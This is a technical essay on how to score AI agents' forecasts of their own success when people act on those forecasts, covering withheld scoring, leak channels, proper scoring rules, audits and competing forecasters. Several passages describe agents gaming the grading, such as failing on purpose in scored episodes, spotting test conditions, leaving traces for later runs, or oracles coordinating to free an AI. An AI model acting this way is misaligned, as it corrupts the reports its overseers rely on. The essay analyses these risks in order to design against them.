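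The developer can solve this by adding a little random noise to the forecasts shown to the manager and recording the numbers the manager saw. The developer can then compare similar tasks that had different forecasts. A sharp cut-off sometimes serves the same purpose. If a program hands over every task with a forecast below 0.5, tasks with forecasts just above and just below 0.5 should be alike except for the handover. This comparison is reliable only near the cut-off, unless the handover has the same effect on every task.

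Noise makes the forecasts slightly less useful to the manager, and the response it reveals still does not cover the case where no forecast is shown. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues also consider forecasts that affect the result only through a recorded decision. If a program chooses the time limit partly at random, and the forecast has no other effect, the developer can treat episodes that received the standard limit after a forecast was shown as if the forecast had been withheld, weighting each by one divided by its chance of receiving that limit. A human manager who reads the forecast may also change the instructions or check the work more closely, and these responses would bias the estimate unless the developer recorded them too.

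## How the forecast can still influence withheld episodes

Withholding a forecast only stops a program from passing that number to its usual readers. The forecast, or the belief behind it, may still affect the task in some other way. Every estimate in the previous section assumes this does not happen. If it does, collecting more withheld episodes would not help, because they would all have the same bias.

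### The agent's own expectations

Suppose a coding agent forecasts a 10% chance of fixing a bug, and a program hides the forecast. The agent starts work in a fresh context, reads the same bug report, again concludes that it will probably fail, and hands in a hasty patch after five steps. It would have had a 40% chance of succeeding if it had kept working.

The forecast is still correct, because the success probability depends on how the agent acts, and this agent gives up early. But a manager who reads 10% may decide that the bug is too hard for the agent, when an instruction to persist would have quadrupled its chances. Withholding the forecast cannot reveal this, since the agent has the same expectations whether or not anyone reads it.

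Psychologists call a human version of this the Pygmalion effect, in which high expectations lead to better performance. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues list it as an example of a prediction that shapes outcomes. A developer can look for a similar effect in an agent by requiring a minimum number of steps in a random half of the withheld episodes and comparing the success rates of the two halves.

### Notes, memory and traces

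An agent that keeps notes can carry a forecast from one episode to another. After a shown episode, a coding agent might write in the repository's notes file that it has about a 20% chance of succeeding on the payment module and shouldn't spend long there. If the next payment task is a withheld episode, the program hides the new forecast, but the agent still reads the old one in its notes. The same problem occurs when attempts at one task are split into shown and withheld copies that share a disk.

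Clearing the agent's files may not be enough. *Emergent stigmergic coordination in AI agents* describes how agents that Anthropic was testing on web-search questions left pieces of their reasoning where later agents could find them, because some commercial websites turn every search query into a lasting public page. One agent worked out that other agents had already searched for the same puzzle. Blocking particular web addresses did not solve the problem. The traces contained search queries, not forecasts, and nobody has established that they helped later agents. But they show that separate runs can share a channel the developer did not know about. The post suggests routing searches through a sandbox, an isolated environment that cannot write to the public web.

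Managers remember forecasts too, so a manager who has read fifty low forecasts for billing tasks may give all billing tasks less attention, including those whose forecasts are withheld. Choosing at random, episode by episode, which forecasts to withhold cannot prevent this. A developer could instead choose whole teams at random and withhold every forecast from them for a month, but would then have far fewer independent comparisons.

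### A second forecaster

Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against asking a second oracle the same question after the first oracle's answer is erased. If E₁ and E₂ are the erasures of the two answers, the first oracle's best answer is E(F | E₁), the expected result when only its own answer is certain to be erased. Armstrong and O'Rourke want E(F | E₁, E₂), the expected result when nobody reads either answer.

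A manager could easily make this mistake. The agent's forecast doesn't arrive, so the manager asks another model how the agent will do. In the running example, the agent succeeds half the time if the manager reads no forecast and with probability 0.3 + 0.5f if the manager reads f. Suppose a program also withholds the second model's forecast 10% of the time, and the trainer grades it only then. The second model does best to report 0.5. The manager reads this in the other 90% of cases, which raises the agent's chance to 0.55. The agent's own best report is then

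0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.55 = 0.545.

The error is small because the second model's reports are honest. If that model had instead learned from shown episodes and always reported 1, the agent's best report would be 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.77. The agent would then get its best grades by exaggerating, because the second model exaggerates.

The second forecaster can also be a colleague who glances at the task and predicts that the agent will fail. A developer therefore needs a rule against seeking other forecasts in withheld episodes. A developer who wants to know how the agent does with the second forecaster's advice can skip the rule, but the correct prediction will then change with that advice.

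### Several forecasters that read one another's effects

A commenter on Wei Dai's post described a related problem that arises even with a single question. If several groups each build a counterfactual oracle and make their own random draws, people can still read the other oracles' answers when one group erases its own. Each oracle then learns from results that the other oracles have influenced.

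For example, suppose a manager reads an agent's self-forecast and a forecast from a separate monitoring model. If either visible forecast is below 20%, the manager cuts the agent's time so short that it fails. Otherwise the agent succeeds half the time. Each forecast has an independent 10% chance of being withheld, and both forecasters have learned to predict near-certain failure.

When the program withholds the agent's forecast, the manager still sees the monitor's forecast in 90% of cases, and the agent fails in all of them. In the other 10%, the manager sees neither forecast, and the agent succeeds half the time. The agent therefore succeeds in 5% of the episodes where its forecast is withheld, so its best forecast is 5%. The monitor's best forecast is also 5%, for the same reason. Both forecasts look perfectly calibrated on their own withheld episodes, although the agent would succeed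 50% of the time if the manager never saw either. If both forecasts had started at 50%, they would have stayed at 50%.

Using one random draw to decide whether to withhold both forecasts fixes this, because the manager then sees neither in any graded episode. With separate draws, the trainer could grade only the episodes in which both forecasts were withheld, but these make up 1% of the total. With four forecasters, all four forecasts would be withheld in only one episode in 10,000. Sharing a draw is easy inside one company but much harder when rival companies supply the forecasts.

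### When a withheld episode looks different

Suppose the prompt for each task includes a line with the predicted chance of success, and a program leaves that line blank in withheld episodes. The agent can then tell from the prompt whether its forecast was withheld. As the section on random withholding explained, it could deliberately fail only in the episodes where its forecast is scored. Even an agent that doesn't do this may behave oddly when the line is blank, for instance by treating the blank as a sign that the task is broken.

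Deleting the line from every prompt removes that clue, but the manager's response can also reveal whether the forecast was withheld. If the developer withholds 10% of forecasts and the manager changes the time limit in 99% of shown episodes, about 92% of the attempts with the standard limit are withheld ones. If the manager changes the limit in only a fifth of shown episodes, the figure is 12%. A developer can make withheld attempts harder to identify by giving each one a limit drawn at random from those that managers commonly choose, as long as the draw ignores the forecast. The agent then forecasts its average chance of success over those limits.

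Current models can often recognise artificial conditions. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 12 models could tell transcripts of evaluations from transcripts of real use. The models' AUROCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. In each of the three families of closed models, the newest model did best.

Models were much worse at telling simulated work from real work when the tasks were the same. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) took coding tasks that staff at the UK AI Security Institute had given to an assistant and reran them in a simulated workplace. Given one transcript of each kind, the best model identified the simulated one 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. All the models did better when the simulated task included an opportunity to sabotage safety research.

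Souly and colleagues distinguish clues in the task from clues in its surroundings. Random withholding removes clues in the task, because the draw does not depend on the task. The near-chance result is therefore the more relevant of the two, though it came from a carefully built imitation of a real coding assistant. Neither experiment involved withheld forecasts.

### People and graders who learn the forecast

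Even when the manager doesn't see a forecast, an engineer who keeps the agents running may see it on a dashboard. The engineer might then restart a crashed run if its forecast was 0.9 but not if it was 0.1. If 10% of runs crash and the agent otherwise succeeds half the time, its chance of success is 50% after a high forecast and 45% after a low one.

A reviewer who knows that the agent was confident may pass a borderline patch. A language model that grades the whole transcript may do the same if the transcript includes the forecasting call. Automatic tests avoid this problem unless a person decides which failed tests to rerun. The simplest protection is to store the forecast where no one can access it until the grade is final.

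### Rewards beyond the current episode

These leaks can occur whether or not the agent wants anything. An agent that cared about its scores in later episodes would also have a reason to exploit them. Critics of the counterfactual oracle argue that shutting it down after each answer does not prevent this, because a nearly identical system will face a similar question tomorrow, and an oracle that wants its successors to do well could still gain by changing the world. Defenders reply that designers can build a system that values only its reward for the current answer. If so, the safety comes from what the system values rather than from the shutdown.

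Commenters on Wei Dai's post discussed whether training would produce such a system. One of them, Ofer, imagined an algorithm that scrambles a model's weights whenever the model fails an episode and leaves them alone when it succeeds. After a long time, the surviving model is probably one whose behaviour also helps it succeed in future episodes. Dai replied that gradient descent, the usual training method, adjusts weights in small steps that each reduce the loss in the current episode, so it should move the model away from sacrificing that episode for a later one. Ofer agreed, but thought his argument might still apply to evolutionary algorithms, which keep the best of many models.

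Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, was less reassured. He argued that a model might have goals that extend to later episodes simply because such models are easier to find in training, especially if its actions in one episode affect the next. Paul Christiano answered that most common algorithms are known to optimise reward within each episode, at least roughly. This rules out a direct incentive from the algorithm, but it doesn't establish which goals a trained model will have.

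The worry about selection also applies to ordinary agents. Suppose a developer trains ten copies of a coding agent and each month keeps the copy with the best forecasting score. A copy that leaves its repositories in a mess may win because its later tasks there fail more predictably. The monthly selection would then reward the mess even though no single training step did. The developer can prevent this by restoring each repository after every episode and comparing the copies on tasks that none of them has touched.

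Other objections assume a far more capable planner. *Oracle paper*, a forum discussion, includes the argument that an oracle might treat its own answer as evidence about what similar oracles have already answered. If it outputs a message that would free an AI, it should think it more likely that an earlier oracle did the same and might now rescue it. Armstrong and O'Rourke worry that two oracles limited to safe five-bit answers could combine them into a dangerous ten-bit one. These plans need a system that understands its situation very well and can coordinate with others without communicating with them, but a note in a repository or a curious engineer can spoil a withheld episode even when the system has neither ability.

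Critics also feared that an oracle with few graded episodes might produce a dangerous message by accident while it was still learning. Defenders thought this extremely unlikely even for long answers, and a self-forecast is only a number. But any agent with a low withholding rate still learns slowly.

### Comparing withheld and shown episodes

A developer can start by comparing success rates between withheld and shown episodes with the same forecast, because an overall comparison can hide a large effect. In the manager example, suppose the agent forecasts 0.2 and 0.6 equally often, and its unassisted chance of success is always 0.5. If it succeeds in 40% of shown episodes after the lower forecast and 60% after the higher one, its average across shown episodes is 50%, the same as in withheld episodes.

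This comparison measures how the readers respond to the forecast, but it doesn't test for leaks. If the two rates match, the readers may be ignoring the forecast, or the forecast may be influencing the withheld episodes too. The developer can tell which by setting the forecast at random.

### Replacing the forecast with a random number

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues define the effect of a forecast using the quantity

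E[Y | X = x, do(Ŷ = ŷ)],

the expected result for a task with features x when somebody sets the forecast to ŷ. The word "do" distinguishes this from waiting for the forecaster to choose ŷ, which it usually does for a reason. *Performative Prediction* gives the example of a system that warns schools about pupils at risk of dropping out. Pupils with high predicted risk should drop out more often, yet if the warnings work, a high prediction makes any given pupil less likely to leave. A plain correlation would get the direction of the effect wrong.

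For an agent, the test works as follows:

1. The agent gives its forecast, f, and a program saves it in a sealed file for grading.
2. The program draws a random number, r, between 0 and 1, which depends on neither the task nor f.
3. In a shown episode, the manager receives r in place of f. In a withheld episode, r goes wherever the program would normally store f, including any log or database that the staff can open.
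4. The developer records r and the result, and measures how much the success rate changes as r rises.

In the manager example, the success rate in shown episodes rises by 0.5 as r goes from 0 to 1, but in withheld episodes it should not change. If it does, a person or process is reading the store.

The test misleads managers in shown episodes, so a developer may prefer the earlier method of adding a little noise to f. With noise of at most 0.1 either way, that method takes about 2,400 episodes to have an 80% chance of detecting a slope of 0.5, compared with about 94 when r ranges from 0 to 1. In withheld episodes, r can use the full range without misleading anyone, because nobody reads it.

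### Asking the agent to tell them apart

To test whether withheld episodes look different, the developer can give the agent pairs of transcripts, one withheld and one shown, and ask which is which. Both should come from the same version of the agent, because in *EvalDetectBench*, which model wrote a transcript explained 11% of the variation in how test-like it seemed. Accuracy well below 50% is also a warning, since an agent that is reliably wrong can still tell the two groups apart.

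A set of questions that worked well for one model understated another's ability by up to 0.08 in AUROC, so Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues choose questions separately for each model. They also assume that the models answer honestly, which nobody has tested. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says of its own monitoring that a model may notice a test without mentioning it, so searching the agent's reasoning for remarks about being graded cannot replace the questions.

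Neither the random number nor the guessing test covers every route.

| Route | Would a random number in the store reveal it? | Would asking the agent to guess reveal it? | Another check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own expectations | No | No | Require a minimum number of steps in some attempts |
| Notes and memory | Only if they copy the stored number | Only if the notes differ between the two kinds | Run some attempts on clean machines |
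| A second forecaster | No | No | Forbid second opinions in a random half of withheld episodes |
| Other systems' forecasts | No | No | Withhold them all together in some episodes |
| Visible differences | No | Yes | Compare the prompts and time limits directly |
| Staff and graders | Yes | No | Have someone without access to the forecast grade again |

### What a null result can show

A test that finds nothing may have missed a small effect. The table gives the smallest effect that each test would have an 80% chance of detecting at the 5% significance level, for an agent that succeeds about half the time. The first comparison assumes far more shown episodes than withheld ones.

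| Withheld episodes, or pairs for the guessing test | Difference from shown episodes | Change in success as r goes from 0 to 1 | Accuracy at telling a pair apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14 points | 49 points | 64% |
| 1,000 | 4.4 points | 15 points | 54% |
| 10,000 | 1.4 points | 5 points | 51% |

With 100 withheld episodes, the random-number test could easily miss a leak almost as strong as the manager's normal response. With 1,000, an estimated slope of zero has a 95% confidence interval of about −0.11 to 0.11. Even a slope of 0.1 can reward an inaccurate forecast. If an agent that reports f has a 0.65 + 0.1f chance of success, it minimizes its expected Brier loss by reporting 0.75, although its chance of success is then only 0.725.

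Effects that cancel out can also produce a zero slope. The staff might respond to a low number by helping with one kind of task and abandoning another, or they might step in only when the number is near 50%. The developer should therefore check each kind of task and each range of r separately, although each will have fewer episodes and a wider margin of error.

Rare leaks are the hardest to find this way. If the staff see the forecast in one episode in a hundred and then respond as strongly as the manager, the average slope is 0.005, and detecting it would take about 940,000 withheld episodes. It may be quicker to store distinctive random numbers, such as 0.73148, and search every prompt, file and message for them.

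## When the forecast will be read: limits of withheld scoring and rules that grade every episode

Even when nothing leaks, withheld scoring trains an agent to estimate how likely it is to succeed if nobody acts on its forecast, but many people who read the forecast want to know something else.

Suppose an agent has a 40% chance of finishing a job alone and an 80% chance with an engineer's help. The manager sends an engineer whenever the forecast is below 50%. Under withheld scoring, the agent's best report is 40%. The manager reads it and sends an engineer, which raises the chance of success to 80%.

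The manager needs the 0.4, the chance of success without help, to decide whether to send an engineer. If a finished job is worth $100 and the engineer costs $30, raising the chance from 0.4 to 0.8 adds $40 of expected value, so help is worth paying for. If the agent reported 0.8 because it expected help, the manager would send nobody. The manager also needs the chance of success with help to work out how much an engineer would add.

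A client who wants to know whether the job will be done needs the 0.8. A forecast of 0.4 is 40 points too low and may lead the client to hire somebody else for a job the agent would probably have completed.

A developer can often solve this by asking the agent for two forecasts. The agent first tells the manager how likely it is to succeed without help, and the trainer grades that forecast only when the random draw withholds it from the manager. After the manager has committed to sending an engineer, the agent makes a second forecast that takes the help into account, and a program sends it only to the client. If the client cannot affect the job, the trainer can grade the second forecast in every episode.

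This is harder when everyone reads the same number on a dashboard, or when the manager keeps changing the plan in response to new forecasts. The developer may then want a single forecast that accounts for its own effect on the result.

### The objection that somebody will read the answer

Heitzig objects to counterfactual questions because a person who asks for a probability "assuming I never learn this answer" already knows that the assumption is false. If the result depends on what that person believes, the answer describes a situation the person is not in.

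The objection is about how people use the forecast, and it doesn't undermine the grading. In a withheld episode nobody has read the forecast, so the assumption is true. A manager deciding whether to help also has a good reason to ask how likely the agent is to succeed without help. But a manager who reads 0.4 and leaves the job alone may still treat it differently than if they had read nothing, for instance by checking on it more often. The withheld forecast would then be slightly wrong even for the manager.

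Asking for a forecast that stays correct after people read it creates another problem, because several numbers may qualify. In Heitzig's example, a founder asks how likely her startup is to succeed, and her investors will also read the answer. Answers of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 would each make themselves correct, though 0.8 only precariously. An oracle that picks one partly decides the company's future, and a capable system could learn to use that choice for its own ends.

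Heitzig's solution is to keep the influence but remove the choice. The oracle reports a set of probabilities that meets two conditions:

- If readers narrow the set down and act on any part of it, the resulting chance of success is still in the set.
- Every probability in the set is the result of some such reading.

The conditions also cover the response to no answer, so the set always contains the chance of success when nobody receives a forecast. A theorem by Knaster and Tarski guarantees that there is a smallest set that meets the conditions. The oracle must report that set, so it cannot choose among the sets that qualify.

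The answer is simplest when the oracle may report only intervals. In the running example, the agent succeeds half the time if the manager reads no forecast. Reading a forecast of 0.5 raises the chance to 0.55, reading 0.55 raises it to 0.575, and further repetitions approach the fixed point of 0.6. Heitzig proves that the smallest interval runs from the starting point to the limit, here from 0.5 to 0.6, if a higher forecast never lowers the chance of success, the chance changes continuously with the forecast, and people react to an interval within the range of their reactions to the single numbers in it.

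The engineer example breaks the first two conditions. A smallest interval still exists and runs from 0.4 to 0.8, as long as no response moves the chance of success outside that range. The interval contains the right answers for the manager and the client, but neither can tell which value in it is their right answer.

Designers also have to choose between variants of the rule, although they can do so openly and in advance. In a numerical version of the founder's question, with a 40% chance of success if the oracle gives no answer, the smallest set had gaps and included 0.1 but neither 0.8 nor 0.9. A variant that must include every self-fulfilling answer gave the whole range from 0.1 to 0.9.

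To find the set, the oracle must predict how people would respond to every possible report. Heitzig would train an internal network to make these predictions, grade it only on accuracy, and leave the search for the set to a separate program. But each episode reveals the response to only one report, and Heitzig leaves open how to learn about the others. Withheld episodes would provide some of the missing data, because they show what happens when there is no report.

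### A predictor with no stake in the result

Bengio and colleagues also want a predictor that cannot use its answers to steer events, but they don't rely on questions about unread answers. Their predictor can predict what would happen if a system released a particular forecast. In the engineer example, it would give an 80% chance of success if the released forecast were 0.4 and a 40% chance if it were 0.8. They restrict the training to keep these predictions honest.

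Their central requirement is consequence-invariant training, in which nothing in the training process may favour a predictor because of what happens when people use its answers. This applies to the training objective, the weight updates and the choice of which saved version to keep.

A developer could easily break the last part of this rule by having two versions of a forecaster each advise the manager in the running example for a month, then keeping the one with the better Brier score. A version that always reports 1 would usually beat one that reports the accurate 0.6, because of how its reports affect the manager. Under consequence-invariant training, the developer must compare the versions on a fixed set of past data. The developer can add the month's results to the dataset for a later training run, but cannot use them to select or adjust the current predictor.

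The formal definition uses rearrangements of possible futures that don't change the past or the probability that the predictor's starting assumptions give each event. Training is consequence-invariant if it treats a predictor and its rearranged counterpart the same way. For example, a process that rewarded predictors for making a fair coin land heads would not qualify, because swapping heads and tails would change which predictor it favoured. Bengio and colleagues train towards the probabilities that follow from the starting assumptions and the data by Bayes' rule, and they prove that this target has the required symmetry.

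They also give an example of its limits. A number moves up or down by one at each step, and the predictor's answers influence the direction. If up and down are interchangeable, a predictor with the symmetry cannot steer the number towards 5 from both sides, because it would have to steer equally towards −5. It can still steer the number towards 0, which stays in place when up and down are swapped. Success and failure at a coding task are rarely interchangeable, so the formal condition may offer little protection for self-forecasts, though the plain rule against rewarding consequences would still apply.

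A separate program, called a scaffold, decides which forecast to release. If several forecasts would stay accurate after release, the scaffold chooses among them by written criteria that people can audit. If none would, it can release the one with the smallest error. In the engineer example, that forecast is 50%. The manager sends nobody after reading it, so the chance of success stays at 40%, 10 points below the forecast. This means a predictor with no stake in the result can still lead to a bad decision if the scaffold's rule is poor. A better rule would give the manager the chance of success with an engineer and the chance without one.

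Bengio and colleagues describe requirements for such a system but do not give a finished training algorithm. They acknowledge that the formal condition is hard to test from a predictor's behaviour and leave its exact relation to the plain rule for future work.

### Scoring rules for forecasts that people have read

A developer who wants to use every episode could grade forecasts that people have read and look for a scoring rule under which the best-scoring report is close to a fixed point. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if a forecast's influence is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, an ordinary proper rule almost never achieves this when the best-scoring report lies between 0 and 1.

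For the Brier score, the size of the error has a simple formula. Let p(f) be the chance of success after people read f, and let s be the slope of p at that point. If the best report lies strictly between 0 and 1, it satisfies

f − p(f) = s(f − 1/2).

If the slope is 0.2 and the best report is 0.9, the true chance is 0.82. The error is never more than half the slope, the same limit that Oesterheld and colleagues derive. In their simulations, the worst cases reached this limit for slopes up to 0.5. A slope of 0.1 can produce an error of up to 5 percentage points, and a slope of 0.5 an error of up to 25.

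They report that errors above 5 to 10 points were common. They also simulated forecasts over five outcomes, with 948 randomly generated kinds of influence. The reported probabilities were an average straight-line distance of 0.10 from the true probabilities and 0.15 from the fixed point. These simulations did not use data on how real readers respond, so they can't be used to predict how large the errors would be with a particular manager.

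With only two outcomes, a trainer can make the error as small as desired by choosing a special proper rule, provided the trainer knows an upper limit on the slope. The proof uses scores that grow exponentially with the forecast. One such rule pays

e^(kf) · (1 + k(1 − f)) for a success, and

e^(kf) · (1 − kf) for a failure.

The error at the best report is then s/k, so a larger k makes it smaller. In the running example, where the slope is 0.5, setting k = 25 makes the best report 0.64, and the chance of success after the manager reads it is 0.62. The error is 2 points, compared with 20 under the Brier score.

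The drawback is that the rule penalizes some forecasting errors far more than others. With k = 25, it penalizes the same error about 22,000 times as heavily on a task with a 70% chance of success as on one with a 30% chance. Training would therefore barely correct the agent's forecasts on hard tasks, where the manager may most need a warning. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with this kind of accuracy has stakes that vary exponentially, so a better formula cannot avoid the problem.

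The original rule always scores a success higher than a failure. A trainer could reverse it so that the outcome changes the score most when the forecast is low, but the reversed rule gives failure the higher score after every forecast. If training credited any of that score to the agent's actions, the agent would learn to fail.

The rule also determines which fixed point the agent prefers if there are several. In an example from the same paper, a newspaper predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and the fixed points are 10%, 60% and 90%. The rule would favour the report near 90%, which helps cause the run. For an agent forecasting its own success, a preference for the highest fixed point may suit the developer, but it could lead the agent to take time that other tasks need more.

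An attempt either passes its check or fails it, so these rules can score self-forecasts. They would not work if the agent had to forecast three outcomes, such as passing alone, passing with help and failing. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, with three outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small when the trainer knows only a limit on how much the forecast can affect the result.

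The rules also need the manager's response to be gradual. In the engineer example, the chance of success drops from 80% to 40% when the forecast reaches 50%, so the slope has no limit. The manager could fix this by sending an engineer with probability 1 − f. The chance of success would then be 0.8 − 0.4f, with a fixed point at about 0.57. Even the Brier score would work fairly well, since the best report would be 0.56 and the true chance 0.58. But with that report, the manager would send an engineer to only 44% of these jobs, even though help was worth its cost on all of them.

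### Training towards the result instead of rewarding the score

A developer can also reach a fixed point with an ordinary proper rule by changing how training uses it. Oesterheld and colleagues describe methods that treat the current chance of success as fixed while adjusting the forecast, then measure that chance again. In the running example, these methods move the forecast from 0.5 to 0.6 in the same steps as before.

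Supervised training on shown episodes works in much the same way, as in the earlier example of company profits. Reinforcement learning on the Brier score instead favours a report of 1, so a developer who wants the fixed point should use supervised training for forecasts that people have read.

This method can fail if the response to the forecast is too sharp. In the engineer example, the agent gets help when the forecast is below 0.5 and succeeds 80% of the time, which pushes the forecast up. Once the forecast reaches 0.5, help stops and the success rate falls to 40%, which pushes the forecast back down.

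If the developer can copy the task, there is another way to remove the reward for predictability. The manager responds to one forecast, f, and two independent attempts then run with that response. If their results are Y₁ and Y₂, the trainer gives the forecast a loss of

(f − Y₁)(f − Y₂).

Because the attempts are independent, the expected loss is (f − p(f))². It lacks the Brier score's extra term, p(1 − p), so a fixed point has the lowest possible expected loss, and making the result more predictable does not lower it further. This follows from simple algebra, but none of the papers discussed here tests it. This method also requires twice as many attempts, and the manager must treat both copies alike without letting the result of one affect the other.

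### Auditing the forecast

Chan considers a forecaster that faces audits as well as a scoring rule. The further a forecast is from the true probability, the more likely an audit is to catch it and impose a penalty.

Adding this penalty to a strictly proper score reduces the incentive to lie but does not remove it. In the running example, where the true probability is 0.6, Chan's formula gives a best report of 0.6 + 0.1/m if the expected penalty is (m/2)(f − 0.6)². The best report is 0.7 when m = 1 and 0.61 when m = 10, and it stays above 0.6 for any finite m.

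Chan proposes paying the forecaster the same amount whatever it reports, so that only the audit penalty depends on the forecast. An honest report then has the lowest expected penalty. Chan acknowledges that the audit already assumes some knowledge of the true probability, and that it is unclear how anyone would impose the penalty on an algorithm.

Both are easier to handle for a developer who can copy an AI agent's tasks and so can audit forecasts by using withheld scoring on extra attempts. The developer can run eight copies of a task without the forecast, average the results, and reduce the forecast's reward by the squared difference between the forecast and that average. The agent then does best, on average, by reporting its unassisted chance of success. Auditing 5% of tasks this way raises the number of attempts by 40%, but the manager still gets a forecast for every task.

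The developer still has to decide which probability the audit should measure. In Chan's model of self-fulfilling forecasts, the chance before anyone makes a forecast is also the fixed point, but in the running example that chance is 0.5 and the fixed point is 0.6.

### Two forecasters in competition

*Joint Scoring Rules* uses competition between forecasters to remove their incentive to influence a decision. Its main example is an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted chance of dying is above 70%. One type of patient has a 90% chance of dying without the extra care and a 20% chance with it. A forecaster that maximised its score would predict exactly 70%, so these patients would get no extra care and 90% of them would die.

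Even when asked for a separate forecast for each possible action, a single forecaster can gain by steering the decision, like the expert on solar and wind energy. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of success alone and a 60% chance with an engineer. An honest forecast has an expected Brier loss of 0.24 if the manager sends the engineer, but only 0.09 if the agent works alone. The forecaster therefore scores better by claiming that help would reduce the chance of success to 5%, so that the manager sends nobody.

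The solution is to ask two forecasters and reward each with its own score minus the other's. A decision that makes the result easier to predict raises both scores equally, so their difference stays the same and neither forecaster gains by steering the manager toward it.

A lie by one forecaster also lets the other gain by being honest. Suppose both claim that help would give a 5% chance of success, and the manager judges each action by its most favourable forecast. If one of them switches to the honest 60%, the manager sends the engineer. The honest forecaster's expected loss is then 0.24, which is about 0.30 lower than the other's expected loss of about 0.54.

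*Joint Scoring Rules* proves that when the forecasters share the same information, the manager takes the best action in every equilibrium and receives honest forecasts for that action. Honest forecasts for the other actions neither raise nor lower the forecasters' scores. The manager can reward them by choosing at random among several actions. Unlike in a decision market, the manager can exclude any action that would be unacceptable under honest forecasts.

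The method did well in a simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes. Models trained without competition learned to steer the decision towards outcomes they could predict. They became the most accurate on the chosen action, but their accuracy across all actions rose early and then fell sharply. The decision maker's results also levelled off earlier and lower. With competition, accuracy and the decision maker's results both kept improving.

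One version of the training scored a model against an identical copy of itself. Another used two slightly different predictions from the same model, made by randomly switching off parts of the network. The second version produced the faster correction mentioned earlier, while the first did only about as well as training in which predictions could not affect the decision.

This theory does not cover an agent's forecasts of its own success, because the agent can change the result after the manager has chosen an action. Suppose the agent forecasts a 20% chance of success, its rival forecasts 40%, and the agent's score is the rival's squared error minus its own. The agent scores 0.16 − 0.04 = 0.12 if it fails and 0.36 − 0.64 = −0.28 if it succeeds. Competition therefore rewards the agent for proving its rival wrong, even by failing on purpose. The trainer still has to keep the forecasting score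 from rewarding the agent's actions.

### Comparing the options

The table compares the methods, using the running example where a single best report exists. It assumes that the agent's actions get no credit for the forecasting score and that the forecast gets no credit for success.

| Method | What the forecast describes | What the developer needs | Episodes used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withheld scoring | The unassisted chance, 0.5 | A random draw that nobody can predict | Only withheld episodes |
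| Brier score with reinforcement learning | Neither the unassisted chance nor the fixed point; the best report is 1 | Nothing about the response | Every shown episode |
| Exponential score, k = 25 | Close to the fixed point, 0.64 | An upper limit on the slope | Every shown episode, with very uneven stakes |
| Supervised training on shown results | The fixed point, 0.6 | A response gradual enough for training to settle | Every shown episode |
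| Product of two errors | The fixed point, 0.6 | Tasks that can be copied | Every shown forecast, with two attempts each |
| Audit on separate copies | The unassisted chance, 0.5 | Tasks that can be copied | Extra attempts for each audited forecast |
| Heitzig's interval | The range from 0.5 to 0.6 | The response to every possible report, including none | Every episode, but each reveals one response |
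| Predictor by Bengio and colleagues | The chance after any specified forecast | Past data that reveal how people respond | A fixed set of past episodes |
| Two competing forecasters | The chance under the action the manager takes | A list of actions and a rival with the same information | Every shown episode |

The fixed point is most useful to someone who wants to know what will happen and has no decision left to make. In the running example, a client can rely on the forecast of 0.6 if the manager has read it too.

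When forecasts have little influence, the developer may not need the special methods. If the chance of success rises linearly with the forecast, by only 5 percentage points as the forecast goes from 0 to 1, grading every shown forecast with the Brier score leads to an error of at most 2.5 points.
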